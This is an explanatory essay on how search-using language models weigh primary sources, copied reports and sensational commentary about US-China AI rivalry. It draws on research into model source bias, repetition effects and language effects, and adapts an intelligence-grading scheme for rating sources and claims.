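# How Language Models Should Weigh Sensational Commentary Against Primary Sources on AI Geopolitics

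## Why answers about AI rivalry go wrong

Many people now ask language models, which are AI systems that generate text, questions they used to ask a search engine. Some of these questions are about competition between states, such as whether the United States or China has the better AI, what the other government is planning, and what will happen next. Much of the writing on these questions follows the race narrative, which holds that the two countries are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. "Advanced AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

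The facts about AI rivalry come from a fairly small number of laws, plans, test results and recorded statements. Far more articles, speeches and posts repeat and interpret those facts, and a model that searches the web is likely to find this commentary first. The model should tell the reader what the evidence supports, with as much confidence as the evidence justifies, and its answer should be judged by that standard.

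### What a model with search does with a question

A model learns from a large body of text during training, then stops learning. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that what the model has learned by then may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. Developers therefore add retrieval, in which a system fetches pages for the model to use in its answer. In older designs the programmer fixes when the search happens, while in newer ones, which engineers call agents, the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often.

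According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. After the first results come in, it may send more specific queries. It then writes an answer, which may include links to sources. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to check the sources.

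A generated answer is one continuous text that doesn't mark which parts came from a web page and which from training, whereas a conventional search engine lists each page separately under its publisher's name. The proportions vary a great deal. In September 2025, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five generative systems. Perplexity's Sonar retrieved an average of 14 pages per query, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could decide for itself whether to search retrieved fewer than one. Given a trending query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, that version answered that he was alive. Newer models have replaced these, but any system that answers from memory about a recent event can make the same mistake. When the researchers repeated questions that called for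 a yes, a no or neither, up to 27% of the responses changed within five minutes.

A model's memory affects its search as well as its answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days and replayed the questions to observe the searches behind the answers. ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved, so a document the search misses cannot appear as a source. But ChatGPT also put brand names from memory into its queries, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. The questions concerned internet providers and business software, so the percentages do not carry over to geopolitics, though the mechanism might. Chen and Koudas did not test this, but a model trained heavily on the race narrative could turn a mild question about Chinese AI policy into a search for who is winning, and an engine that ranks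 pages by closeness of meaning would then return pages written in those terms.

### One claim, three kinds of source

In an invented example, a provincial science office in China posts a public institute's tender to rent 2,000 AI chips for two years, for weather forecasting and "research on general artificial intelligence". The tender is a primary source, meaning the document, dataset, law or recorded statement in which a claim first appears, or the direct record of an event.

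A technology site then runs a short item in English under the headline "Chinese state institute to get 2,000 chips for AGI". Its writer worked from a translated summary and made no calls. The item is a derivative source, a page that repeats or summarises a claim made elsewhere and adds no evidence. It leaves out the weather forecasting, the two-year rental and the fact that a tender is a request that may come to nothing.

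A week later, a columnist writes that Beijing's "secret AGI cluster" leaves America one year to act. The column is commentary, writing that interprets or argues from facts others have established. Commentary is often useful, and a good columnist might have explained what 2,000 chips can and cannot do. This one called a publicly tendered cluster secret and added a deadline without evidence.

Suppose someone asks a model whether China is building a secret AGI cluster. The search returns the column and six pages that copy the technology site, but not the tender, which is in Chinese and has a reference number for a title. The seven pages seem to agree, but they all derive from a single document. A model that replies "yes, according to several reports" misleads the reader, even though it has made nothing up. The supportable answer is that a public institute advertised to rent 2,000 chips, partly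 for weather forecasting, and that the tender is no evidence of a secret programme.

These labels depend on the claim being checked, so one document can carry several. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government on a national AI plan, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission is a primary source on what OpenAI told the government, but on what the Communist Party intends, it is commentary from a company with a stake in the answer.

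### Why the subject attracts exaggeration

Much of what matters in AI rivalry happens out of sight, inside companies and ministries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) lists opacity, intangibility and the dominant role of private firms among the reasons AI is hard to govern. The same features make it hard to report on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Confident claims about AI are therefore hard to contradict.

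Few public documents describe Chinese intentions. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026 by the AI news site Transformer, relies on three of them. The State Council's 2017 plan set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The AI+ Initiative, a later blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Much of what anyone can write about Beijing's aims depends on how they interpret lines like these.

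Readers who don't know Chinese must rely on translations of Chinese sources. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Transformer points out that it suggests use across many sectors. "AGI" is a correct translation, but many English readers will take it to mean a machine that outthinks people.

Answers also go wrong because policy changes quickly. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. The US government has since loosened them repeatedly, as Rendall and colleagues note, and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. An article from early 2023 that describes a tightening blockade was fair when it appeared, but a model that relies on it today, whether retrieved or learned in training, will be wrong unless it accounts for the date.

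### Who gains from which story

AI companies have used the rivalry both to win contracts and to oppose regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified before the US Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned, according to Transformer, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds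 that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between countries and linked American values to unfettered development, and that several senators then adopted that link. A senator's remark in such a hearing may therefore repeat an industry claim.

Commercial interests favour different policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, has called for tighter controls and warned that China could surpass the United States militarily if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth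 more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

Governments want support at home and advantage abroad. When China's top planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine in *People's Daily*, a state newspaper, it may be describing its policy accurately, but it also has reason to reassure foreign readers.

People who argue for restraint also have a stake in the question, because cooperation looks more feasible if China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to avoid provoking a race, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on one. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) challenge the idea of a zero-sum contest. Transformer's article rests largely on a paper that the article's author and editor helped write, and it discloses that the site's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and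 has close links with Anthropic.

Finally, publishers need readers, which can give them a reason to write alarming headlines. In August 2026 TIME ran a set of interviews with OpenAI's leaders, Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). In September the state-owned site ИноСМИ (InoSMI) published a Russian translation, *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), whose headline says the next step "will be very risky". The page's code still contains a neutral version of the title. Three weeks later the site did the same with a Politico interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The headline of ИноСМИ's *"Потеря контроля". Глава OpenAI признал* (2026) begins with "Loss of control", while the title in the code is about Donald Trump's rebranding of AI and the industry's image problem. The headlines alone don't show whether the site made these changes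 for political reasons or to attract traffic.

Publishers now sell advertising aimed at models as well as people. TIME's version of Heath's article for software agents has a block of "Reference Facts and FAQ" about the Project Management Institute directly under the headline. TIME labels the block as sponsored, but a model has to read it before the article itself.

### Alarm, triumph and dismissal

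Writers can misrepresent the hypothetical tender in three ways. The first is alarm, which conveys more threat, urgency or certainty than the evidence supports, as in "Beijing builds secret AGI cluster". The second is triumph, as in "China reduced to renting chips as America pulls away", which presents one institute's budget as a national defeat. The third is dismissal, as in "It's only a weather computer", which omits the tender's line about general AI research.

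All three occur in real commentary on AI. On 30 August 2026 the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели published *Сэм Альтман* (2026), whose full headline has Altman warning that a Chinese victory in the AI race may destroy the world. Only his own words, in English and in context, could show how much of that warning is his. Rendall and colleagues quote an example of triumph, President Trump's assertion that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will stay ahead. Measurements can test whether the United States leads now, but the claim that it will stay ahead is a forecast stated as fact.

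Overconfident dismissals are easy to miss because they often sound sober. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", but a prediction about the near future can't be proven wrong until that time has passed. Shortened versions of critics' arguments against the race narrative can be overconfident too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic, as writing that the story of a US-Chinese contest for dominance started out as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one. He was criticising the narrative's stronger forms. The headline of The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) has no such limits. A model that repeated it without qualification would leave out that the heads of DeepSeek,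 Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all voiced ambitions to build AGI, according to Transformer. Models should present the existence of a race as a disputed judgement.

### An interest is a reason to check

Excluding every source that stands to gain would leave hardly any sources and discard some true claims. OpenAI's statement that China is "determined to overtake us" by 2030 served OpenAI's interests, but the date matches the State Council's published goal. That goal is for China to be a world leader in AI by then, and the determination to overtake is OpenAI's interpretation. Rendall and colleagues, who think the threat from China is overstated, allow that some of the people promoting it probably believe what they say. A reader who knows who benefits from a claim can see which way it might be slanted and what to check, but still has to check it.

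An episode from 2017 shows the difference. In the spring of 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which they discuss in the podcast Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Transformer and an Indian newspaper report, Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, both retell one of its findings. According to this account, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised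 proof but never provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One later said it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman was asking for money, which gave him an obvious interest in the claim and was a good reason to ask for proof. The claim is weak because he offered no proof and the officials' own search found nothing. If they had found the programme, the claim would have been true despite his interest.

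The retellings need the same care. Kanchwala first writes that Altman "reportedly attempted to deceive" the government, then suggests that he may have "outright invented" the threat. Her report shows that he repeated a grave claim he could not support, but not whether he believed it. Transformer's account is more restrained, but it omits that the officials checked. Both pages draw on the *New Yorker*, so they count as one source, however many sites repeat them. A model asked whether China had an AGI Manhattan Project in 2017 can answer that Altman reportedly told US officials it did, that he gave them no proof, and that they looked and found no evidence of one. That record does not establish that China was secretly building AGI or that Altman made the claim up.

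## How language models choose between conflicting sources

The *New Yorker*'s "AGI Manhattan Project" story and its two retellings count as one source. Researchers have tested whether language models treat retellings this way without being told to, and what else makes a model prefer one claim to another. In most of the experiments, they give a model contradictory passages, vary one thing, such as the name above a passage or the number of times it appears, and record how much the answer changes.

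*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is an early study of how language models choose between conflicting sources. It used real web pages that argued for opposite answers to contentious questions. Models favored pages that closely matched the question and took little account of features people tend to value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. The study examined the content of the pages and left open whether the publisher mattered.

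### Whose claim it is

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, choose between conflicting sources. They took details about 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, and wrote equally plausible alternatives. This gave them 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differ on a single point. Because the entities are fictional, the models cannot rely on what they learned in training. The sources are also fictional: local newspapers, government agencies such as a town's civil registry, people with ordinary names, and social media handles like @GrantedMortal7505.

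The prompt shows the two descriptions as tables, asks about the disputed detail and offers two answers, A and B. Instead of reading a written reply, the researchers took the probability the model gave to each letter, first with bare tables and then with a source above each one. Their measure is the difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables don't name their sources, and 62% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the sources. The researchers averaged this difference over all the pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position on the page.

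Every model favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also ranked higher, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

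This order would serve a reader well when a published tender conflicts with an anonymous post about it. It would do worse when a newspaper repeats a rumour about a laboratory and an engineer who works there denies it, because it ranks sources by type, not by who was in a position to know. Schuster and colleagues offer the order as a description of how models rank sources, and write that no ranking is perfect in every context.

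Apart from the names, these pairs give no reason to choose either answer, so a cautious reader would often decline to answer. The researchers reran the comparison with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Only Qwen2.5 32B (59% without sources) and Qwen2.5 14B (56% with sources) ever gave it more than 50%. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the same tendency with longer texts, where models overwhelmingly gave one answer and ignored the contradicting information. Asked about a rival state's plans, a model with this tendency gives a single confident answer when it should report that the sources disagree.

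### Copies and supporters

The models favoured government agencies most and social media users least, so Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows how far each change moved the average preference from its baseline, where each side had one source and one table.

| Social media side of the prompt | Extra supporter? | Extra copy? | Average shift |
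|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | Yes | Yes | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | Yes | No | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | No | Yes | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when it came from two users in two tables, mostly because the same text appeared twice rather than because a majority supported it. When the researchers merged the tables and kept both names, the models stayed with the government's claim. When they removed the second user but kept the second table, the models switched again. An extra supporter added about 6 points and an extra copy about 30, which together come close to the 34 points that both produced at once.

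The 6 points may understate the effect of a truly independent second source, because a second name adds only a few words to a heading, and two users who post identical tables may well have copied them from the same place. The 30 points are harder to justify, since a table repeated by the same user adds no information. Most models even favoured an unsourced claim that appeared twice over a sourced claim that appeared once. Telling models to disregard repetition weakened the bias but did not reliably remove it. Extra training removed most of it in one small model.

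In the invented example of the Chinese tender, the search returned seven pages that all derived from one document. If the search had also returned the tender, the prompt would have contained seven texts against one, a much more lopsided split than in any prompt in this experiment.

The experiment shows that copies can outweigh a better source, but not that a copied news story would move a current assistant by 30 points. The models had to pick a letter at once, without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems do before they answer. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small beside today's leading systems. All the text was in English and presented in tables. The facts were also invented and equally plausible. In practice, a model asked about Chinese chip production has read a good deal about the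 subject in training, and one of two conflicting claims is often much less likely than the other.

### What newer models do with copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used a test that more closely resembled news. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, they found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They then asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true, after showing them one or more reports attributed to invented outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

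| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, plus a note that all reprint one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note that the copies shared one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most discriminating. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which was within the range of chance, and fell to zero when the note about the common source was included.

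Even so, Pro accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. Web commentary often reaches a search engine that way, because each writer rephrases the last. Adding a note that the three versions were rewrites of one story reduced acceptance to 36%. The model did use information about provenance, but crudely. A story that three papers reprint is still one report, so the note should have returned Pro to about 64%. Instead, it took Pro to zero for both true and false claims.

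How much a dependent report should count is a question with a mathematical answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985): if the errors of *k* sources follow a normal distribution with equal variance and correlate with each other to degree ρ, the sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Seven pages that copy one document perfectly have ρ = 1 and are worth one source. If each writer had done some checking, so that ρ was 0.5, the seven would be worth 1.75.

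Shao and colleagues tested models on a similar problem with yes-or-no reports. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives these numbers and how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other, so the correct probability can be calculated. At one intermediate level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 counted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702, without any instruction about double counting. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.640. When the three reports were pure copies and should have counted as one, Haiku counted them as 2.914, almost as if they were independent.

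The strongest models of late 2026 can therefore do the arithmetic needed to discount copies, so arithmetic doesn't explain any failure to do so. But the prompt in this test specified which reports shared a source and how closely they depended on each other, which search results rarely do. In an exploratory variant, the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained all the information needed for the calculation. Opus now weighted the three reports at 1.857, a mild overcount.

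*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions much more than their response to a single message would predict. This is hard to reconcile with the strong repetition bias in the older open models. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can recognise that two sources share an origin and still fail to account for it. GPT-5.5 was shown two publications from the same clinical trial, in each of three sets of documents. It recognised the relationship in all ten attempts per set when asked about it directly, but gave the second publication too much weight in all five attempts per set when a separate task asked it to weigh the evidence. The samples are small, but the task resembles web research more closely than tables of invented birthdays do.

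Search tools can also have an effect similar to repeating a source, because they often cut pages into passages before the model sees them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only whether the model received them as one record or four. In four small open models, splitting one source's text into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered its influence by 9 to 32 points. A long column that a search tool delivers in four pieces may therefore outweigh a short official notice delivered in one.

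### Recognising a better source and relying on it

The gap that appeared with GPT-5.5 also appears when sources differ in quality. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models disputes between two sources, one of which had been right more often. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the model itself supported. Then they swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that relied only on track record would switch sides every time.

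Changing which source had the better record shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none, although all five models identified the better record at least 98% of the time. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. These disputes had no right answer, so the shifts show what each model relied on, not how accurate it was. Two leading models could therefore read the same pages on Chinese AI and side with different ones, each for a respectable reason. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all five were right at least 96% of the time, which suggests that finding a document that decides the question helps more than carefully weighing inconclusive ones.

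Models can also trust a source whose evidence they are able to recognize as flawed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on invented workplace message threads in which four sources, including an in-house analyst and an outside institution, gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source supported an outlying estimate with a plausible method but an impossible statistic, a margin of error of a few hundredths of a percentage point from a survey of 2,400 people. When shown that message alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

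When the task was to produce an estimate from the full thread, the flaw made little difference. Across the study's three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible survey figure in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in about two-thirds of those it endorsed the source anyway. The customer survey is the clearest example because some of the flaws in the other two subjects were harder to catch even in isolation. Commentary on AI rivalry is full of exact-looking figures, such as a lead in months or a date for superintelligence. A model that combines several pages may trust such a figure more because it is precise, without checking how anyone could have measured it.

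### Famous names and learned formats

Tests with invented sources isolate the effect of source type, but real outlets also have reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models from six providers pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with academic journals and online shops. Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong and predictable preferences, which they would not have had if they judged by content alone. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

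Some of these preferences are sensible. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Others depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in 53% when it appeared under its X handle. In a case study with real articles from the news aggregator AllSides, the outlet largely determined which story a model chose, and instructions to ignore the source mostly failed. Users can't find out a model's preferences just by asking, because its stated preferences often differ from the ones it acts on. Schuster and colleagues also found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible and then favoured the other.

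The models in that study were fairly small, and the researchers supplied the stories. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the agent picked just one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the agent favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Putting a favoured site's name on an otherwise unchanged item also made agents more likely to pick it. The searches did not cover news, but an agent that picks a worse hotel because of the website could plausibly pick a worse account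 of a Chinese policy because of the outlet that published it.

A source's format can matter more than its publisher. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) exposed research agents, which search at length and then write a report, to misleading material. They adopted the false claim 61% of the time when it came from a high-authority source and 46% when it came from a low-authority one. Format made a larger difference, with adoption rates of 61% for papers, 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for posts. Much of the boldest writing on AI rivalry appears in long essays and policy papers. These figures suggest that a speculative essay formatted like a research paper could persuade an agent more readily than a news report making the same claim.

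### The user's word and the model's memory

A question can contain a claim, as in "Now that China has overtaken us in AI, what happens next?" The model then has to weigh the user's claim, the retrieved pages and what it learned in training. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of these three sources in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. It uses multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics, adding short assertions of a right or wrong answer and attributing them to the user, a document or both.

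The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 pairings of 27 models with two sets of questions. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened this tendency. In the Llama family, the ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 before that training to 0.85 after it. For questions about geopolitics this is mostly desirable, since a retrieved page should usually count for more than a premise in the question.

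But the "document" here was only an assertion labeled as a document, and models easily gave way to it. Models that had answered correctly on their own kept the right answer only about 31% of the time when a document asserted a wrong one, and about 41% of the time when a user did. When they had been wrong, they accepted corrections in roughly nine cases out of ten. Li and colleagues call this pattern "impressionable", and between 67% and 96% of the models showed it, depending on the questions and the source. The GPT-4o models relied more on their own knowledge than the others. All 27 models are now old, and the questions had answers that a model could work out. A model has little knowledge of its own about last month's export rules with which to check a mistaken page.

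### Nationality and language

Sources on AI geopolitics often come from one of the two rival countries, the United States or China. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how being told an author's nationality affects a model's judgment. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, or an AI model.

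Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. It fell in all four models when the author was identified as "a person from China", with the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

Distrust of Chinese people does not fully explain these drops. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle, and it in effect marked the statement down for not fitting that expectation. On the war in Gaza, the same model agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less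 with American ones. The study measured agreement with opinions, so it cannot show how a model would treat a Chinese budget figure or procurement notice. But it does give a reason to worry that when Chinese writers depart from their government's line, a model might dismiss their views because of where they come from.

A document's language affects how models weigh it, separately from who wrote it. In tests where texts in different languages contradicted each other, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* found that most models ignored information in Russian more often than chance would explain, while several, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemma 3 27B, favoured information in Chinese. Several models also clearly favoured whichever text was in the language of the question.

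*Where's Waldo?* (2026) examined that last effect in more detail. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, generally found the answer when only one document held it, whatever the document's language. When an English document conflicted with one in another language, the same models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Across all the models, agreement with a given account changed by an average of 55.7 percentage points when the question switched between English and the other language. The effect persisted when the researchers swapped which language carried the original fact. A model that finds both a Chinese tender and an English article that misreports it may therefore follow the article when asked in English and the tender when asked in Chinese.

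## Finding the documents that could settle a question, and rating them

If a model works out which document could settle the question before it starts searching, it is less likely to miss a document like the Chinese tender or follow a faulty article instead. It usually has to split the question first, because one question about AI rivalry tends to mix several kinds of claim.

### Splitting the question

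| Kind of claim | Example | Document to look for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Has the institute rented the chips? | The contract or award notice | What it will use them for |
| Quantity | How much computing did it take to train a model? | The developer's technical report | Whatever the developer chose not to count |
| Quantity | How much does a company spend on data centres? | Its annual filing with a securities regulator | How much of that is for AI |
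| Stated policy | What goal does a Chinese plan set? | The plan's original Chinese text | Whether anyone funds it or carries it out |
| Stated policy | May Nvidia sell a certain chip to China? | The regulation in force that day | How officials decide on licences |
| Intention | Do China's leaders want to reach AGI first? | Seldom any single document | Most of the question |
| Forecast | Will China lead in AI by 2030? | None before 2030 | The answer itself |

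Knowing which document it needs also helps a model search. It can look for a Chinese plan by its Chinese title on the issuing body's own site, which is more likely to find it than an English query about China's ambitions. The exact verb matters in such plans, since a government that says it will "explore" a technology has promised less than one that says it will build it. The US government publishes each export rule in its daily journal, the Federal Register, with the date it takes effect. Later rules amend earlier ones, so the model has to check that it has the current version.

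Some of these documents settle less than they seem to. In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek stated that the full training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. OpenAI withheld the equivalent figure for GPT-4, so only outside estimates exist, and an answer should call them estimates. Securities filings are useful because companies face penalties for misstating their spending, but a cloud company's total for property and equipment can include much besides AI. DeepSeek is privately held and files no such accounts.

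In the question "Is China racing to build superintelligence?", "China" could mean the central government, a province or a private laboratory, and "racing" implies hurrying because of a rival, which is more than working on the technology. Once these terms are defined, the yes-or-no question splits into five.

1. Event: has a Chinese government body started a programme to build superintelligence? An order, a budget line or a tender could show that it has.
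2. Quantity: how much money and computing power do the Chinese state and Chinese companies put into the most advanced models? Budgets, filings and technical reports each give part of the total.
3. Stated policy: do China's national plans name superintelligence as a goal? The plans themselves answer this.
4. Intention: do the people in charge want to get there before the United States? Speeches and spending are evidence, but people can read them in different ways.
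5. Forecast: will these efforts produce superintelligence, and when?

The model can now search for five specific things, and it can be firm about some and tentative about others. It is also less likely to mistake an answer to one part for an answer to another. For example, when the head of a Chinese company says he wants to build AGI, that is good evidence of the company's ambitions but weak evidence of the state's. The first part is especially hard to settle because a secret programme would leave few public documents. A search that finds none lowers the odds that one exists but doesn't rule it out.

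### Grading the source and the claim separately

Once the model has found some documents, it has to decide how much to believe them. Intelligence services have long dealt with reliable sources that pass on doubtful stories and unreliable ones that are sometimes right. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a code that grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. NATO still uses it.

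| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The analyst chooses the letter by looking at the source's record. A source with no record, such as an unfamiliar website, gets an F rather than an E, because an E is for sources that have misled people before. The analyst chooses the number independently of the letter, by comparing the claim with what else is known. A 1 requires confirmation from another source. A 5 means the claim contradicts earlier information or breaks sharply with an established pattern, and a 6 means there is nothing to compare it with. The columnist who turned the invented Chinese tender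 into a "secret AGI cluster" might get a C5, because the writer is fairly reliable but a public notice contradicts the claim.

Copies, such as the seven pages derived from the tender, don't justify a rating of 1. A model that uses the code has to check for copies itself, because the number doesn't show what the confirmation consisted of.

The code works only if graders make the two judgements separately, and they often don't. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Work by Miron and colleagues in 1978 suggested that graders let the source's letter guide the number, in which case the number adds almost no information.

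People who read the codes are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports with different codes and asked them which of two camps was more likely to come under attack. He also asked them to put a probability on each code. In a third of the cases, a captain's probabilities did not support his choice.

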